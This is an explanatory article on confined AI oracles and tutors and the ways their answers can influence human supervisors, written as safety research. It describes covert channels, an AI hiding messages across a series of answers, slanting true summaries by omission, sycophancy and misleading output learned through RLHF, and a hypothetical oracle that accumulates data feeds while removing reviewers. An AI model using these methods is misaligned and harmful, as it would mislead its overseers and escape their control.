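# Using a Confined AI as a Tutor or Information Source While Limiting Its Influence on Human Supervisors

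## What is a confined AI, and why use one only for answers and lessons?

A confined AI, or boxed AI, can affect the world only through one controlled output channel, such as text on a screen. An oracle is a confined AI that is only allowed to answer questions. Since at least the early 1990s, writers on advanced AI have discussed such systems as a way to get useful work out of a machine that nobody yet has good reason to trust. People could read its predictions, explanations or solutions to technical problems without letting it send messages, move money or copy itself to another computer.

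Picture a computer in a locked room, with no network connection. An engineer sits down and types a question: will this alloy crack at forty degrees below zero? After a while a line of text appears on the screen. A colleague watches the same screen and keeps a record. The engineer types a reply, enters a score for the answer, and the two of them leave to decide what to do about the alloy. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe nearly this arrangement. Each action of their AI is a piece of text of limited length, printed to a screen, and a human operator types text back along with a number between 0 and 1. The people in the room are the AI's supervisors, a word that covers anyone who questions it, reads its output or decides what it may do. (Some papers say "operator" or "gatekeeper".)

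Even a perfectly confined AI can influence the people who read its answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) identifies this as the problem that remains with perfect boxing, when the AI can affect the world only through its answers.

Influence is any change that the AI's output causes in a person's beliefs, aims or actions, whether or not the AI intends it. Much of this influence is welcome, and a useful design has to allow it. The engineer who asked about the alloy, for example, wanted the answer to change her mind. Manipulation is a narrower and worse kind of influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons they can inspect.

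### The confinement problem

Computer scientists studied a version of this problem long before any AI was capable enough to be worth consulting. A customer who must give private data to somebody else's program to get a result needs to be sure that it will not pass the data to the program's owner. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) named the problem and described it as constraining a program so that it "cannot transmit information to any other program except its caller".

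Lampson listed the ways a dishonest program could leak data. It could write the data into a file that the program's owner reads later. It could hide a message in the bill, since the owner must get a copy. It could also vary how hard it works the machine, so that another program running at the same time can read the message from changes in the computer's performance. The file is an example of storage, which is anything the program can write and an outsider can read. The bill is a legitimate channel, meaning an output the program is supposed to produce. The load on the system is a covert channel, meaning one that was never meant to carry information. In *The AI containment problem*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives AI equivalents of the last two. A text terminal is a legitimate channel, and a cooling fan is a covert one if the AI can send Morse code by changing the fan's speed.

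The simplest defence is total isolation, under which a confined program makes no calls on any other program. Lampson judged this "quite impractical", since even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can carry a signal. He proposed a more workable rule called masking, under which the caller determines everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. For example, if the caller can compute the bill from a published price list, the program cannot hide a message in it. For covert channels, the operating system has to enforce the caller's specification, perhaps by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk traffic. This can use a lot of computing resources, so a caller who can tolerate some leakage may instead limit how much the channel carries. Restricting the form of the bill, for instance, cuts its capacity to a few bits or tens of bits.

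Most of this also applies to the barriers around a confined AI. A cooling fan can leak information just as disk traffic can. The text on the screen is a harder case because Lampson's definition exempts the caller. The program may give its customer any information, because in 1973 confinement protected the customer, and the danger was that somebody else would find out. But a person questioning a very capable AI is the one at risk. Masking does not help either, because the supervisor would learn nothing from an answer whose content they had fixed beforehand. Of Lampson's remedies, only the cap on capacity still makes sense for the answer itself.

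Lampson also pointed out that a program that does bad work leaves evidence in its incorrect outputs, while a leak usually leaves no sign. A manipulative answer is on record, like bad work, but it can go unnoticed, like a leak, because a supervisor who has come to believe it has no particular reason to recheck it.

### How the idea reached AI

The hope of asking a superior machine for help is older than Lampson's note. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes the passage and credits the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler with a more careful version, which would hold such machines within rules or physical confinement so that people could examine their results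 and use them safely.

Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought that physical confinement would fail. He compared the AI to a person locked in a house who can exchange only a little data with masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. At that ratio, five years for the prisoner are less than three minutes for the masters.

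This thought experiment assumes a prisoner who wants to get out, remembers every exchange, and has masters who act on what they hear. Later designs try to remove one or another of these assumptions. Its lasting contribution is the idea that the prisoner could escape through the advice it gives, which may even be good, rather than by breaking out.

*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) connects the security problem with the AI problem. It takes up a question that the philosopher David Chalmers had raised about "leakproofing", which means developing superhuman AI inside an environment from which nothing gets out. Literal leakproofing would defeat its own purpose, because an AI that affects no one is useless and even watching it lets some information out. Yampolskiy restates the task as the "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem" and proposes a protocol for communicating with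 the AI more securely. In his later summary, he calls long-term, secure confinement unlikely and hopes only to give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined the oracle at length and considered various methods of controlling it. Control is easier if the machine sits in one physical location, if people can easily reset it, and if its knowledge of the world comes in a read-only store that they can remove. Supervisors then have a definite place to put walls around, and a definite body of knowledge to give or withhold. Resetting matters most for Vinge's prisoner, who needed years of accumulated planning. (Lampson had imposed much the same condition on ordinary software: a confined program must keep no memory from one call to the next.)

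Today's language models meet these conditions unevenly. They are easy to reset, because a model starts each conversation afresh unless somebody supplies a record of earlier ones. Keeping a model in one place is possible but takes discipline, since it is a file that people can copy and run elsewhere. Language models meet the condition of removable knowledge poorly, because a model's knowledge is spread through the same numerical weights it uses for reasoning and nobody can take it out as a separate part.

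Questions for an oracle fall roughly into requests for predictions and requests for solutions to problems. A prediction is about what will happen (the price of copper next March) or what would happen if people took some step (the effect of a tax cut on employment). A solution might be a design for an alloy that stays tough in the cold. People can score a prediction against events, but those events may depend on who read it. A prediction that comes true because people read it and act on it is called a self-fulfilling prediction. Supervisors can often test a solution before anyone relies on it, but it is still a plan they didn't write, and carrying it out changes the world in ways they may not have thought to test.

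Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that an oracle might in general be safer than an unrestricted AI but "still remains potentially dangerous". Armstrong makes a stronger claim in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, where oracles are "strictly safer than general AIs", even though people remain open to traps and social engineering or may come to depend on the machine. The stronger claim can be defended on the grounds that an unrestricted AI can say everything an oracle can and can also do other things. But this assumes that supervisors would treat both systems the same way. Supervisors who believe that confinement has made the AI safe may ask more of it and check less of what it tells them.

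### Informing and tutoring

Most of these proposals treat the oracle as an information source. It delivers a result, the supervisors use it or discard it, and their ability to judge the next one stays about the same. For example, if the oracle says that an alloy will crack in the cold, an engineer can test the answer by putting a sample in a freezer.

A tutor, by contrast, deliberately changes what the supervisor can understand and judge. If the engineer spends a month asking why metals turn brittle in the cold, she learns new concepts. She will use them to decide which questions to ask, which answers look suspicious and which tests are worth running.

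Tutoring is attractive because supervisors who understand more can catch more mistakes, and in time they may need the machine less, which bears on Armstrong's worry about dependence. Vinge similarly recommended "intelligence amplification", using computers to make people more capable, as another path alongside AI. He complained that research on decision-support software might be too focused on oracular systems, and wanted the user to guide the program as much as the program informs the user. The danger of tutoring is that a slanted course in metallurgy damages the judgement an engineer would need to notice the slant, whereas a wrong answer about one alloy spoils a single decision. Good's docile machine is the extreme case, because it would be teaching people how to control it.

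Answers and lessons also differ in how they can be graded. When Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle predicts a company's share price in three months' time, an automatic system can wait and compare the prediction with the actual price. Cohen and colleagues observe that nobody knows how to program a score for some other tasks, such as constructing good arguments or proposing a promising research agenda, so a person has to score them. They say explicitly that the human in their room is there to widen the range of possible tasks, not as a safety measure. Lessons also need a human grader, and the person best placed to judge a lesson is usually the pupil, whose judgement the lesson has just altered.

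### Reward, episode and bandwidth

Designs for limiting an AI's influence often refer to its reward, the number that designers train or build the AI to make as large as possible. If this number rises when readers are pleased or persuaded, the AI has an incentive to please and persuade them.

An episode is one bounded round of questions and answers, after which the reward is fixed. This boundary is meant to give the AI no reason to sacrifice reward now for an advantage later. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that an oracle whose reward spans many questions might give a series of answers that are each safe alone but dangerous together.

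Bandwidth is the amount of information the AI can send, measured in bits. A message of *n* bits can take at most 2^*n* different forms. A yes-or-no answer takes one bit. Picking one item from a list of 1,024 takes ten bits, and supervisors could in principle read the whole list before asking. A paragraph of 500 characters, stored at eight bits each, takes 4,000 bits, and no one could read all the possible paragraphs in advance.

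### Confinement in late 2026

The strongest public models are far from confined. They work as agents with tools, credentials and network access, and much of their value comes from that access. Strict confinement of a very capable system is still a proposal, and even its advocates tend to leave the engineering to others. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025) proposes keeping many superintelligent systems in isolation, but it leaves the hardware, the facilities and the defences against electromagnetic, acoustic and thermal leaks outside its scope. It also acknowledges that using many boxes raises the risk that at least one system escapes or otherwise influences the outside world in undesirable ways.

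In practice, confinement is mostly used for AI systems under test. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), in *Securing AI testing environments*, tells organisations to contain AI agents during tests of their hacking abilities by limiting permissions, issuing short-lived credentials and rehearsing the emergency shutdown. The guidance explicitly excludes agents in ordinary operation. After OpenAI's agents got past network restrictions and compromised outside services, security experts told Alspach (2026), in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, that tests of the most capable models may need a fully cut-off environment. These measures limit what an agent can reach, but they don't address what its testers come to believe from reading its output.

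*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a kind of oracle that relies less on confinement. The paper contrasts its approach with earlier work that tried to contain a finished superintelligence. The proposal is to train a confined predictor in a way that makes it very unlikely to develop preferences. Training would depend only on fixed data and prior assumptions, never on what happens after someone reads a prediction. The safety argument covers goals the predictor might pick up by accident, but not honest mistakes or people who misuse accurate predictions.

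However, even a predictor with no preferences, and so no intent to influence anyone, can affect events through the people who read its answers. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) questions whether such an oracle could really be singular and isolated, and adds that advice can change the outcome it was meant to inform.

The proposal makes most sense when developers have trained a system and do not yet trust it, but want some answers or teaching from it before they decide what else it may do. It is too late to confine a model that already answers the public over the internet.

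## How can answers and lessons influence the people who read them?

A confined AI can try to influence its supervisors openly, by arguing with them or offering them something. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes a hypothetical oracle that works out which argument will persuade each person and offers them a world free of poverty, war and disease, plus whatever they privately want. In the alloy example, the AI could add a line to its answer saying that with last year's furnace records, it could also predict which batches will fail next winter. The claim may well be true. Supervisors can recognize an offer more easily than most other kinds of influence, and they can agree beforehand on how to respond to one.

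An AI can steer people by choosing which questions to answer. Suppose it may reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", and an engineer asks whether each of five alloys will crack in the cold. It answers "yes" for two, "undetermined" for two more and "no" for the last, so she orders the last. If the AI knew that three of the five wouldn't crack, it chose which of those three she bought, and she would find it very hard to show that it knew more than it told her.

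Withholding some answers also changes how readily people accept the others. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of personal finance decisions, with advice from an AI that either advised on every decision or openly withheld advice on some. People who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of the selective AI's advice, while people who did not tended to accept less. The experimenters chose the gaps at random and kept the quality of the advice the same, so people had no good reason to trust the selective AI more. Supervisors of a confined AI are likely to consider themselves knowledgeable, so they may also accept more of its advice if it openly withholds some.

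True statements can mislead through what they leave out and how they describe the rest. For example, "This alloy passed all twelve tests" is misleading if all twelve took place at room temperature. *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public messages, defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one that the evidence and context support. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), groups of AI models discussed a set of facts, and the discussions that preserved fewer of them were more likely to end in a misleading account, although the correlation was modest (about −0.26 for ethical cases and −0.31 for news).

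An oracle can also influence people through self-fulfilling predictions. If a trusted oracle forecasts that a research group will lose its best people within a year, those people may read the forecast and start looking for other jobs. If they leave, the forecast counts as a success in the oracle's record. But a forecast that the group would keep them might also have come true, in which case the oracle in effect chose the outcome.

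A series of answers can also carry a hidden message or a bias that is not apparent in any single answer. Two hundred replies of "yes", "no" or "undetermined" can hold up to 317 bits, enough for a message of about forty characters to someone who knows how to read it. If fifty answers about energy policy each lean very slightly towards the same technology, a reviewer who examines them one at a time will find each one a defensible judgement. Resetting the AI between questions would not remove the bias, because the model will lean the same way each time.

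Finally, people can come to rely on the adviser. An engineering team whose oracle has been right for a year may stop running its own freezer tests and then sell the freezer, leaving the team unable to catch the oracle's mistakes. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes an extreme case, an oracle so important to the economy that people dare not turn it off. Reliance doesn't always grow with use, though. In the finance experiment, the self-described experts who got advice on every decision accepted less of it as the session went on, even though all of it was sound. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing the advice against their own judgement.

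### What a teacher can shape

A tutor has all these means of influence and some others, such as deciding what the pupil learns first. If the engineer's course on metals begins with cost and reaches brittleness in week six, she may come to think of brittleness as a complication in a problem about cost. The same sentences taught in the opposite order might leave her with a different view.

Evidence on the effect of order comes from search pages rather than courses. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people saw mock search results on disputed topics, some with an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. Their attitudes moved towards the summary's side, and did so more when it was at the top of the page than in the middle. Its position made no such difference to their intended behaviour or policy support. Disliking the summary doesn't seem to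 protect people much. Participants in *First Impressions* (2026) mostly ranked AI summaries below user reviews, but the summaries often influenced them even when they had marked them as unhelpful. The summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them that way.

A tutor also chooses the concepts and examples. An engineer who has learned to describe alloys by their average strength will ask about average strength. If every failure in her course came from careless manufacturing, she will look for careless manufacturing when a part breaks, and may not think to question the design.

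A tutor can change the standards by which the pupil later judges it. Suppose the course teaches her to grade a predictor by its average error. This is a respectable measure that engineers often use, but it gives a good score to an adviser that is nearly always right and occasionally disastrously wrong. If the tutor is that kind of adviser, the pupil will tend to approve it when she checks it this way.

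### Ten proposals, all described truthfully

Suppose a foundation has ten research proposals and money for one. To keep the summaries fair, its staff ask a confined AI to summarise each proposal in four facts, two strengths and two weaknesses. Every fact must be true, and the staff check each one against the original proposal.

Suppose each of the ten proposals has three strengths and three weaknesses, and the staff would give each fact a weight from 1 to 5 if they saw it. They add up the strengths they see, subtract the weaknesses they see, and fund the proposal with the highest total. Proposal 3 is the best, and its greatest strength, worth 5, is that it would settle a question that several other projects depend on. Proposal 7 is the worst, and its greatest weakness, also worth 5, is that the instrument it needs will not exist for two years.

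| Proposal | Weights of strengths | Weights of weaknesses | Total with all six facts | Total with the two weightiest on each side | Total with selected facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 5, 3, 2 | 4, 1, 1 | +4 | +3 | 0 |
| 7 | 4, 3, 1 | 5, 3, 1 | −1 | −1 | +3 |
| Each of the other eight | 3, 2, 2 | 3, 2, 1 | +1 | 0 | +2 at most |

In the last column, the summary of Proposal 3 leaves out its greatest strength, and the summary of Proposal 7 leaves out the missing instrument. Proposal 7 now wins with +3. No permitted summary of the other eight scores above +2, so the AI's choice of facts for them doesn't change the result. The foundation has funded the worst of the ten proposals, even though all forty statements are true and every summary has two strengths and two weaknesses.

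The staff could ask for the two most important facts on each side, which would return Proposal 3 to first place. But somebody has to decide which facts those are, and the staff can't do that without reading the proposals, which is the work they wanted to avoid.

Current models can slant a summary of true facts, but they do it mostly through order and wording rather than omission. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested twelve model configurations on 160 scenarios in which somebody faces a decision, each with three facts in favour and three against. Each configuration summarised the same six facts twice, once with an instruction to be neutral and once with a role in an institution and an aim, such as increasing enrolment, but no instructions on how to pursue it. When given an aim, the models still hardly ever dropped the unfavourable facts. Even the configuration with the largest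 shift in selection tilted its coverage by the equivalent of about one fact in eleven summaries. But the models tended to put the favourable facts earlier, and all twelve described the facts in terms that suited the institution, for example by calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900".

Six facts of about ten words each fit easily into a short summary, so these models didn't have to leave anything out, as they would with ten full proposals. Giannouris and colleagues also measured the summaries rather than their effect on readers, so their results show that an aim slants the summaries but not how many decisions that would change.

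### Influence that nobody planned

In JANUS, the slant came from an aim in the instructions. An AI might also have an aim of its own and choose its words for their expected effect on the reader, so it would write something different if it expected a different reaction. Vinge's prisoner, who plans to escape by giving helpful advice, is an example.

Training can produce much the same text without any such plan. If answers with a certain slant score higher during training, that slant becomes more common, whether or not the model represents the reader. A supervisor who looks only for signs of plotting could therefore find none and still be misled.

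The best-known way this can happen is through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method of training chatbots. People compare pairs of answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and scores new answers. Training then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. No one in this process has to know which answer is correct. Raters who can identify the correct answer pick it, which improves the chatbot, but raters who can't will pick the one that looks correct. The reward model then learns what looks correct to a person with only a few minutes to judge. The chatbot can raise its score by becoming either more accurate or more convincing, and on hard questions becoming more convincing may be easier.

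Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the mathematics for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. In the idealised case, training changes the probability of giving answer *y* to question *x* from π_base to

π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_base(*y* | *x*) · e^(β*r*(*x*, *y*)),

where *r* is the reward and β measures how hard the training pushes. Take a question that contains a mistake by the user. Suppose the untrained model agrees with the mistake 30% of the time, and agreeing earns exactly one point more than correcting it. The odds of agreeing are multiplied by e^β. With β = 1, agreement rises to 54%, and with β = 2 to 76%. A model that began with only a 1% chance of agreeing would still be below 3% at β = 1, so firm knowledge gives some protection.

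Shapira and colleagues tested whether agreeing with a user's mistake earns a higher reward than correcting it. For each question containing a mistake, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions, and the correcting replies scored higher for the rest. As the top-scoring reply was picked from larger pools, agreement became more common on the questions where it had scored higher on average and less common on the others.

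They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who writes the question also rates the answer, because someone who holds the mistaken belief will tend to prefer a reply that shares it. Nobody has yet confirmed this. If they are right, the bias would be worse in the arrangement Cohen and colleagues describe, where one operator in the room both types the requests and enters the scores.

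### What approval training did to human judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran the first systematic test of whether ordinary approval training makes a model better at misleading people. They used two small models of the time, each with about seven billion parameters. The first answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), arguing for its choice between two options, and was trained on one of two reward models built from human judgements. The second wrote short programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests.

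Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program judged the outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements. Approval rose but correctness barely moved, and the judges accepted far more of the wrong outputs:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
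| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges tried just as hard after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the outputs had changed. The trained model supported wrong answers with selected quotations, invented statistics and arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges thought of. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. That comparison is the strongest evidence that the approval-like reward caused the problem, rather than training in general.

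Wen and colleagues call this "unintended sophistry", meaning that the developers did not intend it. The term leaves open whether the model had any aim of its own. They contrast it with experiments in which researchers deliberately build a misleading model. To test detection, they tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. An earlier version of the method had detected this almost perfectly. On the model that Wen and colleagues trained, the probe did little better than guessing. A detector that catches deliberately trained deception may therefore miss deception that arises from ordinary training.

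These 2024 results come from models far weaker than today's and judges who were short of time. They show that the mechanism can work on real people, but not how strongly it operates in current systems.

### Sycophancy since then

Newer studies show that widely used models flatter people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that eleven models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. When a forum's community had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. In one of three experiments, 800 people discussed a real quarrel with either a flattering or a non-flattering AI. Those who talked to the flattering AI felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, people rated the flattering AI's replies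 as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. An exploratory analysis in the team's 2025 preprint suggests that omission played a part, since the flattering AI mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often.

Training on human preferences is only part of the cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three measures of sycophancy to test three open models at each stage of their development. After learning from ordinary text and example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

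Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate two behaviours. Even models trained only on text lean towards an opinion included in the question, and they lean further if the opinion is a professor's. These models rarely give up an answer when the user merely objects, but that behaviour appears once developers train them as assistants. This doesn't fully match the results of Yang and colleagues, who found that models trained only on text gave up 59–78% of their correct answers under challenge. However, those challenges escalated from plain contradiction to citations, while Yao and colleagues asked only "Are you sure?"

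*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) analysed three large collections of human ratings and found only a weak preference for agreeable answers, often strongest where the user was right. When users made unfounded moral claims, however, voters on one public site clearly preferred validation, while raters recruited across five countries slightly preferred answers without it. Information about the user had a larger effect. Placing a matching personal profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across fourteen models.

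Taking human approval out of a confined AI's reward would remove one source of flattery but leave others. A model trained on a lot of human writing, for example, has already learned to defer to professors. Supervisors can easily reduce the problem by leaving their opinions and credentials out of their questions.

Flattering advice doesn't always make decisions worse. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,500 people which way they leaned on tasks such as investing or sharing money, then let some of them consult an AI. The AI gave 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it, yet people who started on opposite sides ended up closer together than those who consulted nothing. Of 249 researchers surveyed beforehand, 82% predicted the opposite. A more flattering version of the AI weakened this convergence but didn't reverse it, and people liked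 that version less.

The disagreement with Cheng and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because they compared a flattering AI with a non-flattering one, not with having no AI. Advice can be slanted and still contain useful facts. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it. Consistent with this, choices converged less among people who used AI less often. Supervisors of a new confined system would have little experience of its slant, so they would find it hard to discount.

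### When honest persuasion serves the persuader

A careful reader could in principle find the flaw in each of the misleading answers described so far. In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Binder (2026) argues that an AI could gain great influence without misleading anyone. The easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find an action that really is in their interest and show them true evidence that it is. An AI that is very good at finding actions that benefit both its listener and itself would therefore be very persuasive.

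Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who became the Democrats' leader in the US Senate when the post carried almost no formal power. Johnson treated the Senate's 203 committee seats as possible trades and persuaded senators to swap them, so that many got assignments they preferred. Each deal left the senators better off and Johnson more influential, even among those who disliked him. An AI could do this with far more people and possible trades. Anyone who refused a deal would bear the full loss alone, while everyone else went on accepting. Competition between AIs might shrink the share each could take, but Binder doubts the competition would stay even, because an AI with a small lead could use its gains to find better deals.

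A strictly confined oracle is badly placed to do what Johnson did, because it interacts with few people and, if its supervisors reset it, retains no memory of them. An oracle that serves forty departments and keeps its records could do it much more easily.

One way to tell influence from manipulation is to ask whether readers would reach the same conclusion after seeing everything the AI left out. The summary of Proposal 7 fails this test, whether the AI planned the omission or learned it in training. Johnson's trades pass, because a fully informed senator would still want the better committee.

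Suppose the oracle tells one department that a sensor feed would improve its forecasts, and tells another that dropping a slow review would save a month. Both departments check the claims, find that they are true, and agree. After a year of such suggestions, the oracle has forty data feeds and very few reviewers. A ban on manipulation would not have stopped any of these steps. To catch the problem, someone has to keep a running total of the access the oracle has gained and the checks that have been removed, and be willing to refuse the next request even when the reasons for it are good.

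## How persuasive are current AI systems?

How easily supervisors could refuse such a request depends partly on how persuasive the AI is. Long before persuasive AIs existed, people began testing this by having a person play the AI.

### The AI-box games

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, reported the results of two role-playing games. He was defending what he called a very strong claim, that a transhuman AI "can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". In each game, Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a computer, and a gatekeeper had to talk to him by text and decide whether to let him out. Both gatekeepers let him out, with only a small sum of money at stake.

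A later player's account, *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, summarises the rules. The game lasts two hours, and the gatekeeper has to keep talking throughout. The AI player can't offer real bribes or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into a release doesn't count. Afterwards the players may announce who won, but they keep the conversation secret unless both agree to publish it.

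Yampolskiy objected that the games were unscientific. *AI-box experiment*, an encyclopedia article, describes the secrecy as contrary to the methods of science. Without transcripts, nobody else can tell which arguments worked or whether they would work again. The article also quotes Yudkowsky on three later games, which he played after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped.

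If these reports are accurate, some people who could win by saying no for two hours will still give in to a clever human who has only text, so a gatekeeper's resolve is not a complete defence. But the games can't show how often gatekeepers would give in, because the players were a handful of volunteers. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, for example, the AI player lost to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reports two wins and proposes changes to the rules. Giving in also does no real harm, and a gatekeeper might do it out of curiosity or to make a point.

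The rules also forbid what a sensible supervisor would probably do. A reader of the frustrated player's account commented that a gatekeeper facing a real AI would often naturally reply that its argument sounds plausible, but that they would like to sleep on it and ask some other smart people.

### Champion debaters against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026. Across the four, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations.

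In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement, from 0 to 100, with one of ten positions on British policy. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a human or an AI that argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

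The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. Every group except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, voted on which issues everyone would argue about. Their pay for each conversation also rose the closer they came to the AI's performance. The table shows how far each group moved people compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved them.

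| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in agreement, points | AI's lead, points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers, typically with about 10,000 career conversations each | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of live practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
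| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved people by about 13 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect separately in the first two experiments, and the largest was 9.9 points. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders.

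These numbers measure influence, whether or not it was manipulative. Most policy questions have no agreed right answer, so an AI could have produced a 13-point shift by misleading people or by telling them something worth knowing. The AI models varied widely in accuracy, with some more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others much less.

### The AI at human speed

The second experiment tried to close the gap from both sides. The coaching tool let the debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, see its instructions, and look up what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterward, they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but they were only about one point more persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance.

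Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies worked much better. Without these limits, it wrote 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore made one version of the AI write about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds. This version tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than two points either way.

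This is encouraging because a confined AI's supervisors control the channel and can impose both limits. But the slowed AI still moved people by nearly ten points, about 70% of its effect at full speed, which made it as persuasive as a world-class debater who had spent weeks preparing. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Some oracle designs restrict answers far more severely, even to a single yes or no, and nobody can extrapolate to those designs from results at 55 words.

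The most likely reason for the drop is that the AI had room for fewer claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across all the human and AI conditions in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits a particular listener, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case, but the data don't distinguish between these explanations.

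Participants were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. A supervisor who reads 37 claims in 15 minutes is in a similar position unless somebody checks the claims afterwards.

An earlier study by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, also suggests that AI persuades people mainly through the information it gives them. The study tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues with over 76,000 participants. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that models that put more facts into their answers were more persuasive, while tailoring answers to a person's attitudes and demographics had little effect. Hiding the supervisors' opinions from a confined AI may reduce flattery,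 but it probably wouldn't do much to limit persuasion through information.

### From opinions to money, and back again months later

People might say they agree with an argument without being willing to act on it. In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, participants talked about donating with either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. A control group talked to an AI about something unrelated. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

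The amounts are tiny. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the experiment therefore overstates its result, since giving away part of an unexpected pound may be weak evidence about real donations. It is even weaker evidence about whether an engineer would connect a confined AI to the internet. The experiment does show that the AI's advantage extends beyond what people say on a questionnaire.

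Most of the effect faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave this time.

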